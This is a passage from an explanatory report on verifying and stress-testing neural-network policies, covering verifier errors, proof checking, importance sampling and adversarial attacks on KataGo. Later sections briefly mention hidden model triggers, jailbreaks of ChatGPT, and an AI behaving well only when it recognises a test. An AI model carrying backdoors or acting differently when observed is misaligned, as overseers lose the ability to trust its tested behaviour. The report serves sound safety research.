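For 50 numbers no larger than 1, this comes to 0.00015. Multiplications add a little more error, and later layers can magnify it. If the total error for the whole network is at most η, engineers can use the verifier to prove that the output stays above η instead of above zero. The proof then holds for any order of additions.

The warehouse robot's policy has no such margin at a gap of two metres, where f is exactly zero. A tiny error there could make the robot reverse at a ten-thousandth of a metre per second, which would harm nobody. A classifier, or a policy that picks one of several actions, is more sensitive because a tiny error can change its choice, but only when two options are nearly tied. A proof with a margin rules out such ties.

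### Networks with reduced precision

Engineers often quantize a network before putting it on a small device, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and power. The errors are then much larger. A common scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step. In the robot's policy, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2), the weights on x are 1 and 2. With a step of 2/127, the 2 is exact, but the 1 lies halfway between 63 and 64 steps. If the software rounds it down, then above one metre the policy becomes

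(126/127)x − (2x − 2) = 2 − (128/127)x

This speed is negative for every gap above 1.984 metres, so the robot reverses in the last 1.6 centimetres of the domain [0, 2]. The verifier had proved that the original policy never reverses there. If the software rounds up instead, the speed reaches zero at 2.016 metres, so the rule still holds on [0, 2].

Quantizing a network to 8 bits can change each weight by up to half a step, or 0.4 percent of the largest weight. That is about 66,000 times the relative error of rounding to single precision. This error can matter even when nobody is trying to mislead the verifier, so a proof for the original network shouldn't be assumed to hold for the quantized one.

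Quantizing a network first and then verifying the quantized version can also make the proof more trustworthy. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order, as long as they don't grow too large for the format. For this reason, Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks as a way around floating-point errors. Szász and colleagues note that fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, allows practically sound verification.

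### Wrong answers from verifiers

The table lists the eight tools that had answers rejected in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, either for being incorrect or for lacking a valid counterexample. It combines two of the lists that Ladner and colleagues published, and the last column is derived from those lists.

| Tool | Accepted answers | Rejected answers | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
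| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |

Many of these were not false proofs. Agate is an early prototype by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it returned. This explanation fits the results on the largest benchmark, where 662 specifications were false and the organisers rejected 661 of Agate's answers. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, had three answers rejected on the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu. At least two must have been false alarms, because ACT had correctly refuted all but one of the false specifications. SobolBox, which only searches, is more worrying because its two rejected answers were probably false proofs.

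Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a condition but were within a small tolerance of it, so a proof and a counterexample for the same specification could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then ran the network on a fixed version of a standard program and checked the output. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details of the program they chose.

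A proof counts as correct in the competition unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can easily go unnoticed. On one benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT received credit for proving all 200 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On a set of more conventional image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's builders had removed most specifications with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. In 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark, but those proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's proofs may be valid, but the competition was unlikely to detect errors in them.

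Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks and kept only those that strong searches failed to find. Any proof of the affected specifications must be false. Three of the four verifiers they tested returned such proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for 10 of the 20 planted counterexamples in networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of an image. Both used a library that wrongly assumed the windows always lie edge to edge. Its developers have since fixed this.
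- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 49 counterexamples in networks with smooth activation functions or transformer layers. Its developers suspect a problem with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

No tool gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks. This is reassuring because most verified policies are networks of this kind. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, though, because the tools often ran out of time, and those runs couldn't have produced a false proof. Agreement between two verifiers is also weak evidence if both use the shared library.

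Developers can also adapt to a test whose answers they know. Kaulen and colleagues report that every specification in the 2025 competition's version of this benchmark had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid mistakes there by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also included true specifications. α,β-CROWN's only rejected answer and eight of NeuralSAT's came from this benchmark. Another test uses networks built from 3SAT formulas, with 50 true and 50 false specifications. All of SuperSimple's rejected answers and CORA's only one came from the 3SAT test.

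### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. The usual remedy, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, is for the verifier to record the steps of its proof so that a much simpler program can check them and users have to trust only that program.

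For a ReLU network, the record can list the cases that the verifier considered and, for each one, a combination of inequalities that leads to a contradiction. For the robot's policy on [0, 2] with both ReLUs active, a violation requires x ≤ 2 and 2 − x < 0. Adding these gives 2 < 2, which is impossible, and the checker only has to do this addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that a suitable combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

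The checker may have faults too. Marabou's developers wrote its first checker in C++, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that users had to trust its rounding and its code. The paper presents a replacement in Imandra, a programming language in which developers can also prove their code correct. According to *PICID* (2025), this was the only formally verified checker for such proofs, and it worked only for small networks because it did not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. PICID instead writes its proofs in a standard format used by logic solvers, so existing checkers can read them.

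The proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37 to 82 percent on average and the checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but the verifier takes 7 to 20 percent longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on proving the rule for a smaller network and proving that this network is a valid substitute for the original. The organisers of VNN-COMP call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal.

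Users with a checked proof don't need to worry about bugs in the verifier, but they still need to know whether the deployed network matches the one in the proof. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, a perfect checker will accept it even though the processor running the network rounds its results.

### Proofs about a simplified copy

Bak and Tran's proof covered a rounded version of the collision-avoidance system. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, replace the networks altogether. In their simulated task, five drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and send each other coded messages. Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree to imitate each drone's network, using 100,000 examples of its decisions. On new examples, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time.

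The program PRISM then calculated the probability of events such as a collision within a 200-step episode. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. To check whether these results held for the original networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran those networks in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Event in an episode | Calculated for the trees | Simulated with the networks |
|---|---|---|
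| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Finding all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture of a target | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. They also give a worst-case bound. If the tree and the network disagree on a share ε of decisions, and an episode has H steps, then

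Pr(harm with the network) ≤ Pr(harm with the tree) + H · ε

The two produce identical runs until they first disagree, and by the union bound, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H · ε. The bound on the probability of a collision in a full episode is therefore 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203, or 420 percent, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100 percent. The bound passes 100 percent at 48 steps, and it can't confirm the required collision limit of 1 percent even for a single step, because ε alone is 2.1 percent.

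Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound guarantees nothing in practice, and they rely on the simulations instead. Confirming the 1 percent limit over 200 steps would require the tree to disagree with the network only about once in 29,000 decisions. Larger trees are unlikely to achieve this, since agreement rose only from 97.9 to 98.3 percent when Farooq and Iqbal let the trees grow from about 1,800 to 4,200 decision points.

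If disagreements were independent, a drone's tree and network would disagree about four times in a full-length episode, and nearly 99 percent of full-length episodes would contain at least one disagreement. The tree and network can therefore match closely in safety only if most disagreements are harmless, and only the simulations show that they are. By the rule of three, 300 simulated episodes of the networks without a safety failure would have been enough to support the 1 percent limit, without any trees. The trees are easier to inspect, but the safety evidence for the networks comes from the tests.

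The calculation for the trees isn't a strict guarantee either. It models each drone's neighbours from 1,000 sample episodes, and Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that it never underestimates the collision probability. For seven drones, they estimate that errors in this model could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the calculated probability of 0.41 percent. The total would then be 2.09 percent, which is above the 1 percent limit, although they write that it would stay well below.

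These results apply to drones that start at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that other starts, such as drones clustered together, could be safer or less safe. They can easily recalculate the probabilities for the trees with new starting positions, but the trees may then match the networks less closely. In the original tests, 68 percent of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within message range, which would happen more often with clustered starts. A surrogate can therefore become less accurate under the same shift that engineers want to study.

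Engineers could avoid the problem by deploying the trees, but in this task the trees would be somewhat less likely to find all the targets.

### Where verified software usually fails

Ordinary verified software gives some idea of how often such problems arise by accident. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers must keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the proved guarantees. *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Jones, 2017), a post to a mailing list on system safety, reproduced the study's abstract. Faria (2017) replied that the abstract might mislead readers, and quoted a passage in which Fonseca and colleagues report finding no bugs in the verified protocols themselves despite more than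 eight months of work. The bugs were in the specifications, the tools around the verifier and the code that connected the verified part to the rest of the computer.

MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the 2017 study, explains that such failures can happen because a verified program still relies on an operating system and other unverified parts, and its developers can make wrong assumptions about them. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* similarly argues that code based on a formally specified protocol is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software testing, but the 2017 study also supports this conclusion.

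Three systems are too few to give a failure rate for neural networks, but they suggest looking first at the code around the network. If the robot's sensor measures in centimetres, it reports a gap of 1.5 metres as 150, and the policy commands a speed of −148 metres per second. The proof is still valid on [0, 2], but 150 is far outside that range.

When nobody is trying to mislead the verifier, mistakes of this kind probably matter more than floating-point rounding, which a small margin can usually cover. Verifier bugs are a moderate concern with established tools and familiar types of network, and a larger one with new tools or unusual layers. The invented figure of 0.1 percent for an invalid proof is reasonable in the first case but too low in the second. It is also far too low if engineers have quantized the network or replaced it with a copy since the proof without bounding the difference.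 Nobody traced a crash in the Turtlebot or racing-car trials to rounding or a verifier bug.

Engineers can catch several of these faults at once by running sensor readings from the proved domain through the complete deployed software and comparing the outputs with the proved limits. ACT similarly compares sample runs with its own bounds while it verifies a network. Any output outside the limits means there is a fault in the verifier, the arithmetic or the connecting code.

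## Stress testing as the alternative source of evidence

One simple stress test compares the deployed software's outputs with proved limits. Other stress tests need no proof and work on systems that no verifier can handle. Testers can take hard conditions from a fixed list, search for failures, or sample in a way that makes rare failures common. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on which method they used.

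### Fixed suites of hard conditions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A stratified test splits ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately. A shifted test measures average performance on a new distribution, such as photos with simulated snow. A contrastive test changes one input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

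The usual unit of testing for vehicles is a driving scenario. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios at four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words, such as "one car overtakes another". An abstract scenario puts this into a formal language, a logical scenario adds parameters that can vary, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

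ROADLOGIC automates the step from an abstract scenario description to concrete test runs. In one example, the overtaking car must start 10 to 20 metres behind the other car in the same lane and end up 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, a motion planner turns it into realistic paths, and a monitor discards any run that doesn't match. The formal methods ensure that the test is the intended one, but they don't prove that a car will pass it.

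When a model passes every test in a fixed suite, the result covers only the conditions tested. If testers drew the cases at random from a stated distribution, the rule of three also gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate under that distribution, where n is the number of cases.

### Networks that look equal until conditions change

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the training distribution that was not used in training. The warehouse robot's two policies, ReLU(x) and f, are a small example, since they give the same output for every gap in the training range.

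To see how much this matters in practice, the team trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains photos of familiar objects in varied settings.

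| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of the ResNet-50 networks score between 75.7 and 76.1 percent on unaltered photos, but between 15 and 24.5 percent on pixelated ones. The correlations between a network's score on unaltered photos and its scores on corrupted ones were all compatible with zero, although with 50 networks a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

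Even a large held-out test is therefore weak evidence about new conditions. Adding test photos would make the 75.9 percent figure more precise, but networks that handle pixelation well and networks that handle it badly would still get the same score, so the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1.

The seed explains only a small part of the failures, though. All 50 ResNet-50 networks lost roughly 56 points on pixelated photos, while they differed from each other by a few points. Comparing the networks with each other would reveal those differences but not the much larger loss they share.

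In the second case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photos from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera set had only 287 photos, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was statistically significant in a test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types and clearly different on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have chosen between them from ordinary test results.

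### Searching for failures

Falsification uses an optimiser to look for conditions under which a system breaks a rule. It usually works as follows:

1. Turn the rule into a safety margin, a number that is negative when a run breaks the rule. For the rule that the warehouse robot must never reverse, the margin is the lowest speed the policy commands during the run.
2. Decide what the search may change, such as the starting gap.
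3. Simulate a run and calculate its margin.
4. Let the optimiser propose conditions that should lower the margin, and repeat until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose the leader drives at a steady 0.5 metres per second, each run lasts ten seconds, and the search varies the starting gap between 0 and 2 metres. For starting gaps below 0.5 metres, the lowest speed equals the starting gap. A search that begins there moves down to a gap of zero and stops at a margin of zero, which is not a violation. Between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the margin is always 0.5, so the search has no slope to follow. Above 1.5 metres, practically every run ends with the robot reversing.

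The simplest remedy is to restart the search from random points. Each restart has a one in four chance of landing above 1.5 metres, so ten restarts miss the violation about 6 percent of the time. But testers of a real system can't calculate this figure, because they don't know how large the violating region is. When falsification finds nothing, they can conclude only that this search, with this budget, found no failure. They could make that result more informative by planting known faults in the system and measuring how many the search finds, as SoundnessBench plants counterexamples to test verifiers.

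Searches also differ in what they look for. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no gradients or training and searches for varied situations in which game-playing policies do badly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searches for sequences of legal moves after which a model of a board game produces an illegal move. One attack always plays the move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability. Another plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, which pushes the game away from the training distribution.

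Adaptive stress testing aims for the opposite kind of failure, the likeliest one. Engineers first developed it for prototypes of the collision-avoidance family that includes ACAS Xu. It starts from a model that gives a probability to each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. A learning algorithm then chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to maximise

log p(d₁) + log p(d₂) + … + log p(d_T), provided that the run ends in failure,

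where d₁ to d_T are the disturbances in one run. In practice, the algorithm receives each term as a reward at that step, plus a large penalty at the end if the system survived. The penalty is usually smaller for a near miss, so that the algorithm can learn from runs without a failure.

Suppose the robot starts half a metre behind the leader, and in each of the first three seconds there is a 1 percent chance that the leader speeds up to 1.2 metres per second. After two spurts in a row, the gap is about 1.2 metres and the robot catches up again, but after three, the gap is 1.95 metres and the robot reverses a moment later. The robot fails only if all three spurts occur, so adaptive stress testing should find that sequence and its probability, which is one in a million.

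In a realistic system, many paths lead to failure, and the most likely one may account for only a small part of the total probability. Which failure is most likely also depends on the disturbance model, and can change when conditions shift. Again, a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. The method is more useful than plain falsification for deciding what to fix first, because it avoids failures that require very unusual conditions when a more ordinary one exists.

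### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Importance sampling gives the failure rate itself. Testers draw runs from a distribution S in which dangerous conditions are common, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this. If q(x) is the probability (or density) of a run x in deployment and s(x) is its probability under S, the estimate from n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · q(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ)

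where F(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer, because a failing run that is ten times as common under S counts a tenth as much. The only condition is that S gives some probability to every failure that can occur in deployment.

For the robot, testers could raise the chance of a spurt from 1 percent to 50 percent in each of the three seconds. One run in eight then fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If 125 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is

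125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001

or one in a million, with a standard error of about 8 percent of that figure. Ordinary random testing would need about 143 million runs for the same precision.

Testers can also reuse these runs to estimate the effect of a distribution shift. If spurts become three times as common in deployment, the weight rises to (0.03/0.5)³ = 0.000216 and the estimate rises to 27 in a million. Testers still have to know how the distribution will change.

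The estimate can be far too low if S neglects a cause of failure. Suppose a sensor fault, which occurs in one run in 100,000, also makes the robot reverse. The true failure rate is then eleven in a million. If the testers raise only the chance of spurts, they have a 99 percent chance of seeing no sensor fault in 1,000 runs. In that case they would report one in a million, too low by a factor of eleven, with the same small standard error.

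Importance sampling is good at measuring a known kind of failure, but a clean result from it is weak evidence that there are no failures. If none of the 1,000 runs had failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate under S at 0.3 percent. But runs without spurts are almost eight times as common in deployment as under S, so the upper limit for deployment would be about 2.3 percent. A thousand clean runs from deployment would have given a limit of 0.3 percent.

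### What a set of clean scenarios leaves open

Developers of autonomous vehicles rely heavily on scenario-based tests because waiting for rare dangers on the road would take too many miles. Zhao and colleagues argue that such tests need a statistical basis before anyone can use them in a formal safety argument. Developers often decide when to stop by coverage, such as whether they have tested every type of scenario. But full coverage doesn't give the remaining risk, which is

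p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_n p_n

where wᵢ is the share of scenario type i in actual driving and pᵢ is the vehicle's failure probability in it.

Suppose a vehicle passes ten random tests in each of 100 scenario types. At 95 percent confidence, ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent in a type. If one type makes up 90 percent of driving, the tests can't rule out an overall failure rate of 23 percent. A thousand passes in tests drawn from actual driving would limit the overall rate to 0.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept, which requires an estimate of each type's share of driving as well as the test results.

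They also show that neither approach is always better at finding faults. The next table illustrates their argument with invented figures. It compares 1,000 tests drawn from actual driving with ten tests of each of the 100 scenario types, for a fault that occurs in only one type and causes a failure in one drive in 5,000.

| Where the fault lies | Chance that random driving finds it | Chance that scenario tests find it |
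|---|---|---|
| A rare type (0.1% of driving) that fails 20% of the time | 18% | 89% |
| A common type (20% of driving) that fails 0.1% of the time | 18% | 1% |

Scenario tests do well when failures cluster in rare situations, because random driving hardly ever reaches them. In the second case, 990 of the 1,000 scenario tests cover types without the fault. The comparison would change if the testers also searched for the hardest cases within each type.

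### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

The clearest case of stress testing exposing weaknesses in a strong policy comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

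Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed and trained only on the adversary's moves, so the adversary learned to exploit this one opponent rather than to play Go well. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

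The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a hand-written rule about passing.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched version. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it won 97 percent of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits and 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, where a single move takes more than an hour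 on high-end consumer hardware.

People can copy the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other Go programs.

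KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Its record in ordinary games was a fair guide to how it would do against ordinary opponents, but not against a very different one.

No verifier could have settled whether an opponent can beat KataGo, because a proof that none can would have to cover hundreds of moves, with a search before each of KataGo's, in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The network's size alone is not the obstacle, since verifiers have handled an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Stress testing works unusually well in Go because the rules are a perfect model of the environment, so a failure found in simulation is also a failure in a real game. This was not true of the tests with the racing car or the Lincoln sedan.

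### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more training on ring positions. For the second, they trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the vulnerability came from the usual convolutional design.

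| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
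| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences held. The "gift" attack was new. It relies on KataGo needlessly giving up two stones and then being unable to recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained on one often failed on the next.

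The nine-round experiment is the most useful one for judging test suites. The final defender beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it would have passed any test based on them. Yet an adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. Once developers have trained a system on a set of hard cases, passing those cases is poor evidence that it can handle new ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes the same cycle in image classification, where each defence worked against known attacks but then failed against new ones.

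The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh adversary won only 4 percent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work, reports that the retrained ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

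The weakness may still have been exploitable in 2026. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the eight-time world champion Ke Jie says that people can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This is a player's account, not a measured win rate. By comparison, 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he became the first person to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026.

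### The two kinds of evidence side by side

| | Verification | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every input or run in the stated domain | The conditions tested, plus what statistics supports for random samples |
| Specification | A formal rule | Some way to recognise a failure, which can be a person's judgement |
| Environment model | None for a single decision, essential for whole runs | None in real trials, otherwise a simulator |
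| Failure rates | Zero inside the domain if the proof succeeds, otherwise usually unknown | Estimated by random or importance sampling, but not by a search |
| Cost | Can grow exponentially with the network, and rises with the number of steps | Rises with the rarity of the failure or the effort of the search |
| Size of system | Small to medium networks, and mostly small ones for whole runs | Anything that runs, including complete vehicles |
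| Clean result | No violation in the domain, if the model and the deployed network match the proof | An upper limit on the failure rate for random samples, or "this search found nothing" |

Verification needs a formal rule and stress testing doesn't, which matters because people can often recognize a failure without a rule that defines it. Anyone can see who won a game of Go, for example, even though nobody has written down what makes a move good. People can also see that a car turned too late or that a robot hesitated. A verifier can't use such judgements until someone has turned them into conditions on inputs and outputs.

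Neither formal verification nor stress testing covers conditions that nobody thought to include. Someone has to specify the domain for a verifier, the things a search may change, and the distribution for importance sampling. Real trials are the exception, because an unexpected shiny wall can still ruin a run, but they reveal only what happens to occur at the test site.

### Combining search, proof and trials

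A quick search for counterexamples refutes most false specifications, so researchers usually search first and attempt a proof, which takes more computation, only for the specifications that survive. After a successful proof, there is no point in searching the same model and domain again, so any further tests should examine the proof's assumptions.

A partial proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a verifier proves a policy safe in conditions that make up 98 percent of deployment and returns no result for the rest. In the formula for scenario types, the failure rate for the proved part is zero. About 60 clean tests in the remaining conditions bound the failure rate there at 5 percent, and so the overall rate at 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent. Without the proof, the same bound would take about 3,000 clean tests. This reduction holds only if the environment model is accurate in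 the proved part and the 98 percent figure is correct.

Several of the studies described earlier applied both methods to the same system. Verification found failures that the tests had missed in ACAS Xu and the Turtlebot policies, but the racing car failed in trials in ways the proofs had not revealed. The tests of ACAS Xu and the Turtlebot policies were weak, though. It would be much harder for a verifier to find failures missed by an adversary trained as thoroughly as the one in Go.

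## The dispute over proofs for general-purpose AI systems

The systems discussed so far each do one job, such as steering a car, classifying photos or playing Go. Some researchers want safety claims about far more general AI to be based on proofs too. Much of the disagreement is about new conditions, because a general-purpose system will meet situations that nobody listed in advance and may create some of them itself.

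### The case for proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) only by building it so that it provably meets their requirements. The AI would supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and people would check the proof without having to understand how the AI works.

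In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm from the network as Python code, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof guarantees correct answers on unfamiliar inputs, provided that users run the code instead of the network. It also requires an exact definition of what is being proved, which exists for addition but not for "harm".

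The fullest version of the argument comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

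The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is closed-loop verification with a much larger environment model. They rank possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People's overall judgement |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
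| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people |
| 6 | – | Comprehensive hand-written rules |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context |

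They expect hand-built models, like those for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, to reach level 4 or 5. This seems too generous, because one team they cite, Ivanov and colleagues, left reflections out of their hand-built model of the racing car's scanner.

The case against relying on tests is easier to accept. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic code. A verifier probably couldn't find that trigger either, but a sound verifier would run out of time rather than report that the model was safe.

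They also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is better evidence for engineering theory than for formal proof, since most bridges have never been formally verified.

### How the approach would handle new conditions

Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume the distribution will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Tests are evidence about deployment only if the test conditions are similar enough to those in deployment, and an AI might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the world model, whether or not the situation looks like a test.

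They therefore propose a broad world model that includes every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimates what could happen. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities and proving that the specification holds for each one.

In the earlier model of the warehouse robot, the leader drove at a steady 0.5 metres per second, and the robot never reversed from any starting gap under 1.5 metres. If the leader can instead change speed at any moment to anything between 0 and 1 metre per second, the robot still never reverses from any starting gap of up to one metre. At a gap of exactly one metre, it drives at 1 metre per second, as fast as the leader can go, so the gap can't grow. The proof now covers every pattern of driving within the speed limit, including patterns nobody has seen, but it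 covers fewer starting gaps. It no longer works from a gap of 1.2 metres, where the robot drives at only 0.8 metres per second and a fast leader can pull away. If the leader's speed limit rises to 1.1 metres per second, no starting gap is safe.

A similar problem would arise with a chatbot. If the world model allows users to do anything with an answer, almost no useful answer can be proved harmless.

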